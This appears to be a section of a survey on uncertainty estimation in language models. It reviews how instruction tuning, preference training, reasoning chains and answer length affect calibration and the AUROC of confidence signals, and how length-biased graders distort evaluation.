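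Calibration plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made the contrast between models before and after post-training widely known. The base model was well calibrated and the instruction-tuned one much worse, as Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) recount in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*. Later papers report similar results. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reports expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 14% to 20% for several preference-trained models. Further training on questions with marked answers cut these to between 2% and 7%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three stages of one Mistral-7B lineage after grouping answers by meaning. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised-only versions were better calibrated.

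Müller and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 comparison on open-weight models from five providers, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. Most instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on a single option, a pattern they call polarization. The main exceptions were some Mistral models. Some reasoning models also showed less polarization, depending on the provider.

ECE rose more in some models than in others after instruction tuning, partly because ECE is a poor measure of polarization. If a model gives every answer a confidence of nearly 1, its ECE is roughly its error rate. A polarized model that gets 95% of the questions right therefore has a low ECE of about 0.05, even if its confidence is no lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

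These results establish that instruction-tuned models are often overconfident. They don't show whether the ranking of right and wrong answers changed.

A polarized confidence signal can still rank answers well. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, asked Qwen3-4B whether its own answers were correct and used the normalized probability of "Yes" as confidence. On TriviaQA, confidence was below 0.1 for 25.0% of answers and below 0.9 for 30.6%, so fewer than 6% lay in between. The AUROC was still 0.829, but with so few answers in the middle range, it is hard to adjust a threshold gradually.

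### How much variety disappears

Liu measured the effect on repeated sampling more directly by drawing ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from models at different stages of training. The table shows how often all ten answers fell into one group and the average number of groups per question.

| Model | Stage | All ten in one group | Mean number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
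| Qwen3-14B | aligned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B | base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B | supervised | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B (Zephyr) | supervised and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu 3) | supervised | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu 3) | supervised, DPO and further reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Variety drops sharply in Qwen3-14B, and compression doesn't explain the drop because both versions had their weights compressed in the same way. Liu calls the loss an "alignment tax" and concludes that DPO is the main cause, but the evidence for blaming DPO in particular is thin. In the Mistral lineage, the percentages stand for 0, 3 and 8 questions, and supervised training reduced the mean number of groups about as much as DPO did. In the Tulu 3 recipe, variety rose a little after the supervised stage, although that change combines the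 effects of DPO and further reinforcement learning. Both recipes used $\beta = 0.1$, so the strength of the penalty can't account for the difference between them. Qwen has not released a version with supervised training alone, so nobody can tell which stage caused the largest drop.

The size of the effect also depends on what counts as the same answer. Liu grouped answers mainly by wording, putting two together when their sets of letter pairs overlapped by at least 40%. Base models tend to continue a prompt in many styles, so this method may overstate how much their answers differ in substance. When Liu used models that judge whether one sentence implies another, the aligned Qwen3-14B's answers fell into a single group on only 6% to 9% of the questions. With a method based on numerical representations of the sentences, they did so on 79% of the full set of 790 questions.

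The result also depends on answer length, which the main comparison capped at 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the cap to 200 tokens cut the share whose answers formed a single group from 32% to 8%, partly because longer texts share less wording even when they make the same point. The direction of the change seems solid for Qwen3-14B, but the 28.5% figure was measured on short answers under one grouping rule.

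Semantic entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones on questions where all ten answers fell into one group, but token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.603 on those questions. Liu also found that mean token entropy in the Mistral lineage fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after supervised training and 0.776 after DPO. Liu gives no AUROC for the separate stages, and a lower mean doesn't show whether token entropy became better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

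On science and mathematics questions, agreement among sampled answers can remain useful after alignment. In a separate part of their study, Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long answers from instruction-tuned and reasoning models, with ten samples per prompt. Answers that recurred more often were more likely to be right, and this frequency was the best calibrated of the four signals they tried. P(True) was close to 1 for nearly every answer in several models and had no meaningful relation to correctness. This part of the study included no base models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

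### Does preference training invert confidence?

The most useful evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, because they measured AUROC before and after different kinds of training. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data from seven tasks, using a different method for each copy. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label on four classification tasks and as the probability of "Yes" in self-evaluation on the other three. The figures are averages over all seven tasks.

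| Version | Share right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised training | 0.820 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 0.806 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 0.813 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO left the ranking almost unchanged, and DPO made it slightly worse. The lowest AUROC on any task was 0.629, for DPO on grade-school mathematics, down from 0.773 at the start. ECE improved in both cases, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy.

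The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so this experiment tests additional preference training rather than the step from a base model to a chat model. The training data also included self-evaluation questions, so supervised training directly targeted the skill being tested. The experiment is still fair evidence that preference training can raise accuracy without reversing the relationship between confidence and correctness.

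Some aligned models have signals with AUROCs below 0.5. Liu reports 0.427 for P(True) on TruthfulQA, with a 95% interval of 0.408 to 0.446, and 0.399 on the changing facts of FreshQA, with an interval of 0.366 to 0.432. These inversions are clearer than any Liu found with token entropy. On TruthfulQA, the model rated 89.7% of its answers true, but only 41.9% were correct. If we treat the rating as a yes or no, these percentages and the AUROC imply that the model rated about 96% of its wrong answers and 81% of its right ones true.

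Liu sees the inversion on the factual questions as a failure of self-assessment in models trained with RLHF, but gives no comparable figures for a base model. The share of correct answers also matches neither of Liu's two marking methods, so the result is harder to check. On grade-school mathematics, P(True) was 0.608. If preference training caused the inversion, it must have done more than sharpen the ratings by a fixed power, since that would have preserved the order of ratings in a two-way choice.

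The way a signal is computed can also invert it. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the raw probability that Gemma-3-4B gave to its chosen label had an AUROC of 0.457 on yes-or-no questions about a passage and 0.427 on sorting news articles. Dividing it by the total probability of all the valid labels raised the AUROCs to 0.788 and 0.718, so the model's preference among the labels was informative. Raw probability also falls when a model puts weight on tokens that are not valid labels, such as the opening of a longer reply, and that weight can vary between questions for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right.

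Preference training is probably not necessary for an inversion either. Mason and Anand write that their inversion of stated confidence persists across pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, though they give no figures for the pairs. Tao and colleagues also found that token probability was slightly inverted in a base version of Mistral-Small-3.1. We therefore can't attribute an inversion in a chat model to preference training until someone runs the same test on its base version.

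## Reasoning before the answer

Many chat models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The effect of this reasoning on confidence is easier to isolate than the effect of preference training, because some models can run with long reasoning on or off without changing their weights.

### What the answer token measures

When a model answers a multiple-choice question directly, one token carries the whole decision, and its probability reflects how the model weighs the options. A model that reasons first has often settled on an option before it writes the letter. With $q$ for the question, $c$ for a chain of reasoning and $a$ for the answer,

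$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, c)$$

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer token is conditional on the one chain of reasoning it wrote. Suppose 60% of a model's chains lead to option B and 40% to option C, and the model always assigns a probability of 0.99 to the conclusion its chain reached. Its overall probability for B is about 0.60, but the answer token in any single response has a probability of 0.99, whether the answer is B or C. Nearly all the uncertainty is in which chain the model writes, while the answer token's probability measures how strongly that chain commits the model to its conclusion.

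Bahuguna tested this by drawing new samples of about 600 tokens each from Qwen2.5-7B, again 64 for each GPQA-Diamond question. For samples that disagreed with the model's most frequent answer, Bahuguna measured the margin at the answer, which is the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the next most probable letter. If the model were still undecided when it wrote the letter, these margins should have been small. On 69 questions set aside for the test, the median margin was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one. The result fits a model that commits to an answer earlier in the chain, though Bahuguna inferred this from the answer token and did not observe the commitment directly.

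Margins like these can carry little information about correctness, but they weren't anti-correlated with it. Across all questions, 82.0% of right answers and 76.2% of wrong ones had margins above 10 nats, which gives an AUROC of 0.53 when that threshold is used as a two-level signal. Among samples for the same question, the difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −5.0 to 2.2), so the margin did not detectably help choose between disagreeing answers. By contrast, the token probabilities that Kumaran took from models answering directly had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80. The models and most of the questions differ, but the commitment account predicts a gap in this direction.

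A model can also commit to an answer very early in the chain. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) cut chains short and sampled several continuations from the same point. For 67% to 92% of problems, the continuations agreed strongly after only the first 10% of the chain. Some of these problems were probably easy enough for the model to reach the same answer without any chain, so early agreement doesn't prove that the opening of the chain fixed the answer.

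### More confidence, especially in wrong answers

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in seven models, including GPT-4o, on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. Reasoning raised average confidence in every model, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. This narrowed the gap between them, but right answers still had higher confidence on average.

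The confidence gap between right and wrong answers can narrow without making the ranking worse. Wrong answers start with lower confidence, so they have more room to rise. Suppose reasoning multiplies the odds of every chosen answer by nine. A right answer at 0.90 rises to 0.99 and a wrong one at 0.60 rises to 0.93, so the wrong answer gains 33 points and the right one only 9. Their order is unchanged, and so is the AUROC. Fu and colleagues give no AUROCs, so it is unclear how much of their result comes from this ceiling effect and how much from a real loss of information.

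They do show that changed answers aren't the whole explanation. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, reasoning still raised ECE in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. They attribute this to the model predicting the answer from both the question and its own argument, so an argument for an option makes that option more probable even if the argument is bad. In one example, a muddled argument about allergic reactions added about 10 percentage points to the model's confidence in the correct answer, which it had already chosen without reasoning.

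More reasoning can also raise a model's stated confidence in wrong answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On questions that a model got wrong at every level, average stated confidence rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between low and high effort. The paper reports this as a rise in expected calibration error (ECE), which equals average stated confidence when every answer is wrong. To know whether confidence became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, we would also need to know how it changed for right answers.

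Calibration improved where extra reasoning solved more problems. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and cut ECE by 5.5. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger benefit. Six reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings, and they became better calibrated as they reasoned. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to habits such as exploring alternatives and backtracking. Mei and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning within a model, while Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. Both findings can be right if reasoning helps overall but extra effort on a question the model can't solve mostly adds confidence.

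A model's stated confidence can reflect doubts and corrections from anywhere in its chain of thought, which the probability of the answer token may no longer reflect. But reasoning doesn't make stated confidence a pure estimate of correctness. Kumaran found that in four reasoning models, too, stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

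### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Althoubi ran the most controlled comparison, using Qwen3, which has a setting that turns long reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi tested the 8B and 32B versions both ways and counted each setting as a separate model. The other four models were two Olmo-3-Think models, which always reason, and two Gemma-3 models, which have no reasoning training. Each of the eight models answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples. The problems came from three mathematics sets (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice sets (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro).

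With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B still worked through each problem before answering. It wrote about 1,700 tokens per problem with reasoning off and 7,100 with it on, so the experiment compares an ordinary worked solution with a much longer chain of reasoning.

For each model, Althoubi fitted a predictor of correctness on MATH-500 that combined six signals: the log-probability of the answer, the entropy at the answer token, agreement among samples, length, a count of hedging words, and a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal state). A positive weight means that the predicted chance of a right answer rises with that signal when the other five stay the same. The table shows the weight on log-probability next to the AUROC of answer-token entropy alone, averaged over the five benchmarks, with low entropy counted as confidence.

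| Model | Long reasoning | Weight on answer log-probability | AUROC of answer-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | +0.129 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | −0.176 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | −0.080 | 0.517 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | −0.379 | 0.521 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | always | −0.101 | 0.621 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | always | −0.249 | 0.598 |
| Gemma-3-12B | none | +0.298 | 0.453 |
| Gemma-3-27B | none | +0.211 | 0.458 |

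Turning reasoning on changed the sign of the weight for the 8B model. For the 32B model, the weight was negative with reasoning on or off, and Althoubi claims an inversion only for the smaller model. The proposed explanation is that log-probability after a long reasoning chain reflects how firmly the model committed to an answer during the chain, and that firm commitment is a bad sign on problems the model gets wrong.

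However, a negative weight in a joint fit is weaker evidence of anti-correlation than an AUROC below 0.5, because the weight depends on the other signals in the fit. A signal can correlate positively with correctness while the part left after accounting for other signals correlates negatively, as with Kumaran's ratings after subtracting token probability. Suppose log-probability has a correlation of 0.20 with correctness, agreement has 0.60, and the two correlate at 0.50. In a linear fit, the weight on log-probability is negative because it has the same sign as 0.20 − (0.50 × 0.60) = −0.10, even though log-probability on its own is higher on average for right answers.

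The table suggests something like this happened. All four models with long reasoning have a negative weight, but their answer-token entropy has an AUROC above 0.5. The two Gemma models have positive weights and AUROCs below 0.5. Entropy and log-probability are different signals, but at a single token they usually move together. On MATH-500 itself, where Althoubi fitted the weights, Qwen3's entropy AUROC ranged from 0.586 to 0.618 across all four cases.

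The fit also rests on few errors. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B got about 170 of its 4,000 MATH-500 samples wrong, and only 25 problems had two or more wrong answers. Althoubi fitted each predictor once, without confidence intervals. Turning reasoning on also changed the weights on the other signals, with the weight on agreement falling from 1.943 to 1.018. The sign change is therefore a reason to test the log-probability by itself, but it doesn't yet establish that reasoning reverses its relationship with correctness.

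Some of Althoubi's entropy results are directly inverted, but the inversions don't track the reasoning setting. On MATH-500, all the Gemma and Olmo models had AUROCs below 0.5, from 0.389 to 0.478. Olmo-3-Think-32B had the lowest, yet entropy was useful for the same model on AIME, another mathematics test, where its AUROC was 0.803.

Entropy over the eight sampled answers, rather than at the answer token, had average AUROCs of 0.828 to 0.879 in all eight models. This fits the commitment account well, because if the uncertainty lies in which chain the model writes, it should show up across several sampled chains but not at a single answer token.

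### Wrong answers that coincide

Repeated sampling works less well if different chains lead to the same mistake. Althoubi measured this with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to a problem, picked at random from the samples, are the same. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$,

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If six of eight samples are wrong and give the answers 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 20, the index is (3·2 + 2·1 + 0) / (6·5), or 0.27. It would be 1 if all six answers were the same and 0 if all were different.

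The next table gives the average index, along with the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 size | Collision index, off → on | Mostly wrong, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.114 → 0.034 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 → 0.487 | 0.118 → 0.030 |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.798 → 0.170 |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 → 0.193 | 0.787 → 0.139 |
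| AMC | 8B | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.305 → 0.060 |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 → 0.594 | 0.314 → 0.048 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.470 → 0.339 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.609 → 0.744 | 0.388 → 0.273 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.214 → 0.150 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 → 0.771 | 0.186 → 0.114 |

Collisions rose in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also removes the easier errors, so the index might have risen only because harder problems were left. Althoubi checked this by keeping only the problems on which the model made at least two errors in both settings. Collisions still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. Several of the differences could be due to chance, and the ten comparisons share two models and five sets of problems, but the consistent direction is convincing.

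However, reasoning cut the average share of problems answered mostly wrong from 0.369 to 0.136. Wrong answers agree more often with reasoning on, but agreement remained a good signal overall. At 8B, turning reasoning on lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks together. Reasoning leads to fewer errors, but a larger share of them seem to repeat in every sample, where semantic entropy can't catch them.

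### Weighting the votes

Althoubi tested whether giving confident samples more weight improves on a plain majority vote, which can settle on a wrong answer. The tests covered seven ways of weighting votes, eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five were significantly better or worse at the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would be expected to produce up to 14.

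This is partly because weighting seldom changed the chosen answer. Weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. A strongly inverted signal would have put that figure below 50%, so the confidence signals look weak rather than inverted. A small benefit would also be hard to detect with only eight samples per problem.

Bahuguna found that majority voting lowered the chance of a right answer on most GPQA-Diamond questions, which raises the problem of when to vote. Bahuguna tested a rule based on agreement among eight samples, accepting their answer if at least 75% agreed and otherwise taking a vote among 64. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.368 with this rule, compared with 0.369 from always using 64. A rule based on average token entropy did no better, because the answer is one token among about 600 and the average mostly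 measured how predictable the prose was. Entropy averaged 0.223 nats over the whole response and 0.054 at the answer.

Althoubi attributes the failure of agreement in Bahuguna's test to error concentration. Error concentration may contribute, but long reasoning can't have caused the failure in the first place. Bahuguna's models had no reasoning training, and turning reasoning on in Qwen3-8B reduced the share of GPQA-Diamond questions that it mostly answered incorrectly.

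### Uncertainty along the chain

If the model makes its decision during the reasoning chain, the chain should contain information that the answer token has lost. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer et al., 2026) measured uncertainty at every token in five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. It summarised each chain by its average uncertainty near the beginning, middle and end, how steeply uncertainty fell, and how closely the fall followed a straight line. A classifier trained on these features predicted correctness on GSM8K with AUROCs of 0.727 to 0.807. Uncertainty was generally lower in correct chains and fell more steeply.

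Classifiers given only the first 300 tokens reached an AUROC of up to 0.801, though a solution to a grade-school problem can be nearly complete by then. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, the same kind of classifier had less consistent results, scoring from 0.519 to 0.799. The classifiers learned from marked answers whether a high value of each feature suggested a right or wrong answer. One feature, an estimate of how unsure the model was about its final answer for lack of relevant training, was lower when the answer was wrong. A user who treated a low estimate as a sign of correctness would have trusted the wrong answers more, but the classifier could reverse the estimate's sign.

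Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for the point in a chain of reasoning where token uncertainty best predicts failure. They trained classifiers on the first 128 to 2,048 tokens and compared them with classifiers trained on the whole chain. In what they call committed failure, the model commits early to a wrong line of reasoning, and including later tokens makes prediction worse. In persistent uncertainty, each further stretch of tokens improves it. By Bahuguna's count, 14 of their 23 combinations of model and test had a commitment point. A few of the 14 may be due to chance, because choosing the best of several early windows somewhat favors them over the whole chain.

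Token confidence measured along the chain of thought can be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara et al., 2026) compared right and wrong samples for the same problem, using five reasoning models and four mathematics and science benchmarks. For Ministral3-14B, three measures of token confidence along the chain had AUROCs below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, from 0.318 to 0.421. The measures use the same token probabilities, so these are closer to four results than to twelve, but this is still one of the clearer inversions on record. In the other four models, the same measures ranged from 0.413 to 0.755 and were mostly above 0.5. One possible cause of the inversion is that wrong chains repeat themselves, since repeated text is very predictable.

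These figures compare samples within each problem. Over a whole benchmark, Ministral's token confidence could still be higher for right answers if it is higher on easy problems. The inversion matters most to someone using confidence to choose among several responses to one question, because they would tend to pick a wrong one.

Iwase and colleagues got better results by testing whether a chain leads to the same answer twice. They cut each chain after 75% of its tokens and had the model finish it again. On a set of hard science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced its answer 66.0% of the time when the answer was right and 22.3% when it was wrong. This signal had AUROCs of 0.537 to 0.801 across the five models, and 0.652 to 0.759 for Ministral. It also improved voting. If a problem has only two possible answers and the model reproduces right and wrong ones at rates $r_C$ and $r_W$, a vote weighted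 this way finds the right answer, given enough samples, whenever its share exceeds

$$\frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

At the rates for GPT-OSS-120B, that is about 25%, while a plain majority needs more than 50%. The method uses extra tokens for every chain, but it usually reached the accuracy of a large plain vote with fewer total tokens, by a median factor of 4.6.

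## Answer length

Models that reason before answering write much longer responses, and length alone can change how a confidence signal ranks answers. Signals that add up token log-probabilities tend to fall as an answer gets longer. Averaging them avoids this, but it can hide one low-probability token among many predictable ones.

### Adding up and averaging

Suppose a model gives a right answer of 12 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each and, on another question, a wrong answer of 2 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. The total probabilities are

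$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54, \qquad 0.8^{2} = 0.64$$

The wrong answer has the higher total, even though the model gave every token of the right answer a higher probability. Averaging per token ranks the right answer first, with 0.95 against 0.80 for the wrong answer.

In other cases the average is the one that fails. Suppose the model writes a wrong name with a probability of 0.3 and then nine stock tokens that repeat the wording of the question, with a probability of 0.99 each. The average is

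$$\left(0.3 \times 0.99^{9}\right)^{1/10} \approx 0.88$$

This is higher than the score of a one-token right answer with probability 0.7. Three stock tokens would have been enough to raise the wrong answer's score above the right answer's. Total probability ranks the two answers correctly, with 0.70 for the right answer and 0.27 for the wrong one.

*U-Space* (2026) tested padding directly by lengthening the reasoning between a fixed question and answer without adding information that should change the model's certainty. The added length affected uncertainty estimates in opposite ways, which the paper attributes to different rules for combining token values.

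### Correcting for length

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured these effects in translation, news summaries and grade-school mathematics. They fitted one straight line to uncertainty against answer length, and another to answer quality against length. The table gives the slopes for Llama-3.1-8B. A positive slope means uncertainty or quality rises with length.

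| Task | Summed uncertainty | Average per token | Mean token entropy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English (WMT14) | +0.445 | −0.076 | −0.113 | −0.027 |
| News summaries (XSum) | +0.142 | −0.261 | −0.283 | +0.062 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | +0.418 | −0.109 | −0.098 | −0.277 |

Summed uncertainty rose with length on all three tasks, while both averaged uncertainty scores fell. The quality of the German translations was not significantly related to length, so the uncertainty trends on that task are pure bias. In mathematics, longer solutions were more often wrong but tended to have lower averaged uncertainty, which pushes the averaged scores towards an inversion.

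To remove the trend, Vashurin and colleagues subtract the uncertainty that the line predicts for an answer of $L$ tokens from the measured uncertainty $u$:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha L + \beta)$$

The next table applies this to the four invented answers, using the summed negative log-probability as $u$, with $\alpha = 0.05$ nats per token and $\beta = 0$.

| Answer | Outcome | Total probability | Average probability | Corrected uncertainty |
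|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens at 0.95 | right | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 2 tokens at 0.8 | wrong | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 1 token at 0.7 | right | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| name at 0.3, nine tokens at 0.99 | wrong | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The AUROC is 0.75 for total probability, 0.5 for the average and 1 after the correction. The corrected result depends on the slope, because if $\alpha$ were above about 0.104, the padded wrong name would again look more certain than the one-token right answer.

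Where quality changes with length, the correction would also remove useful information. For summaries and mathematics, Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit the quality line on examples with known quality and added its trend back. They judged the result by dropping the most uncertain answers first and tracking the quality of the rest. A score of 0 is no better than dropping answers at random, and 1 is perfect. On GSM8K, the correction raised Llama's score from 0.30 to 0.38 for the per-token average and from 0.34 to 0.40 for mean token entropy. Both scores were above 0 before the correction, so length had weakened the signals without inverting them.

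The closest result to an inversion came from Finnish-to-English translation, where one signal was the summed negative log-probability, averaged over several sampled translations. It scored −0.04, −0.07 and −0.01 for the three models, slightly worse than random, and the correction raised these scores to 0.27, 0.20 and 0.28. The uncorrected scores were probably low because XCOMET, the automatic quality measure, gave longer translations higher ratings, while the summed signal gave them higher uncertainty. Under COMET, another quality measure, which showed no significant trend with length on this dataset, the uncorrected scores were positive, at 0.08 to 0.21. But length can't be the whole cause, because XCOMET ratings also rose with length in one of the Russian-to-English datasets, where the same signal scored 0.31 to 0.34.

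A straight line also fits sums better than averages. If every token contributes about the same uncertainty, the sum grows in proportion to length. The average for the wrong name with probability 0.3 follows a curve, falling from 1.20 nats for the name alone to 0.61 after one stock token and 0.13 after nine. Vashurin and colleagues also tried curves, with mixed results. For Llama's mean token entropy on Czech-to-English translation, the score was 0.58 with a line, 0.46 with a quadratic and 0.59 with a cubic. They warn that a line may be too simple for dialogue or multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty can rise and fall in phases.

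### When the grading depends on length too

An AUROC also depends on which answers the grader marks as right. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what grading errors do to it. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the confidence signal, their formula simplifies to

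$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a + b - 1)\left(\text{true AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71 and one of 0.40 becomes 0.43. Random grading errors pull every signal's AUROC towards 0.5. They can't invert a working signal unless the grader is so bad that $a + b$ is below 1, and on average they don't change how signals rank against each other.

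Grading errors that depend on answer length do more harm when the signal also depends on length. For example, a test might have two short answers and two long ones, with one right and one wrong at each length. A signal that depends only on length and is higher for short answers has an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects the long right answer, the measured AUROC rises to 0.83. With the same grading error, a signal that is higher for long answers would get 0.17, an inversion caused entirely by the grading.

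Many common graders behave like this because they measure word overlap with a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. Its F1 version combines recall (the share of the reference that the answer covers) with precision (the share of the answer that matches the reference). If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/6. Its F1 is 0.29, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the grader marks it wrong.

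Santilli and colleagues found length bias in the F1 versions of ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1, in the SQuAD dataset's word-overlap score, and in BERTScore and SentenceBERT, which compare numerical representations of the texts. Answer length does not affect ROUGE-L recall, but a model can raise its score by listing several answers. Two other graders, AlignScore (a model trained to check factual consistency) and a prompted Qwen2.5-72B, showed no length bias and agreed best with human annotators, who judged 450 answers.

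The ranking of signals depended on the grader. Across four question sets and four models, answer length alone did about as well as proper uncertainty methods under the overlap and similarity graders, but came last under the two language-model graders. Some published rankings may therefore partly reflect that the grader and the uncertainty signal both score short answers higher. A language-model judge can cause a similar problem if the same model also produces the confidence signal, because its grading errors may correlate with that signal.

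Length bias may have affected Liu's results on TruthfulQA, where grading by word overlap marked fewer than half as many answers correct as grading by a language model. If word overlap rejected long correct answers, it would produce a gap in that direction, but Liu's figures don't show whether length was the reason.

### Length as a confidence signal

Length can also be a useful signal under reliable grading. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) treated shorter responses as more confident. They compared six reasoning models with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of the same size, on ten datasets and with three prompts. For the 32-billion-parameter models, they put length and stated confidence on the same scale and added them, which did better than either alone in 110 of 120 cases.

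Althoubi measured length on the same eight models and five benchmarks as the other signals. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple makes available to app developers in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*. The figures for Devic and colleagues are averages over their ten datasets, while each of the other figures comes from a single benchmark.

| Study | Models | Questions | AUROC of length |
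|---|---|---|---|
| Devic and colleagues | Qwen2.5, no reasoning training | mostly knowledge and exam questions | 0.557–0.631 |
| Devic and colleagues | six reasoning models | the same | 0.596–0.756 |
| Althoubi | eight models | open-ended mathematics | 0.757–0.965 |
| Althoubi | eight models | multiple choice | 0.521–0.798 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Apple's on-device model | TriviaQA | 0.513 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Apple's on-device model | GSM8K | 0.680 |

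(Althoubi cites a 2026 version of the trace-length paper and gives its ranges as 0.56 to 0.60 without reasoning training and 0.62 to 0.79 with it.)

Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes length informative. One alternative explanation they considered is that hard questions need longer reasoning and also produce more errors. On 10,000 mathematics problems sorted by GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, length still had an AUROC above 0.5 within each level, so it contains some information beyond the rating. The levels were coarse, though, so difficulty probably still varied within each one.

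The other explanation is that GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, divides the reward or penalty for a response by its length. A wrong response therefore gets a smaller penalty per token if it is long, which encourages models to make wrong responses longer. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that omits the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant. The division is therefore not needed for the effect, though both gains were small.

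Althoubi disagrees that reasoning training is necessary. On MATH-500, length had a mean AUROC of 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without, and Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning training, had the highest value. Althoubi's explanation is that length varies widely with difficulty in open-ended mathematics and much less in multiple-choice questions.

The Gemma result is good evidence against the stronger claim. The Qwen3 models are weaker evidence, because their weights have been through reasoning training even when reasoning is switched off. Answer format doesn't explain everything either. On TriviaQA, which asks for free text, the AUROC of length was 0.608 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.841 for OpenThinker2, a reasoning model built on it, with the same questions and prompt. More likely, length is informative whenever a model writes more on questions that are hard for it. Most models do this when they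 work through a mathematics problem, but they may need reasoning training to do it on trivia.

Right responses are sometimes longer than wrong ones. On NonambigQA, a set of short factual questions, length had AUROCs of 0.422 and 0.439 for detecting wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B with two of the prompts, so right answers tended to be longer. With 1,000 questions, values this low are unlikely to be chance. But a third prompt, which asked for five guesses, gave 0.647 on the same questions. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that most models scored slightly better when they reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its responses and 0.58 on the longest, though the scores within each quarter varied a lot.

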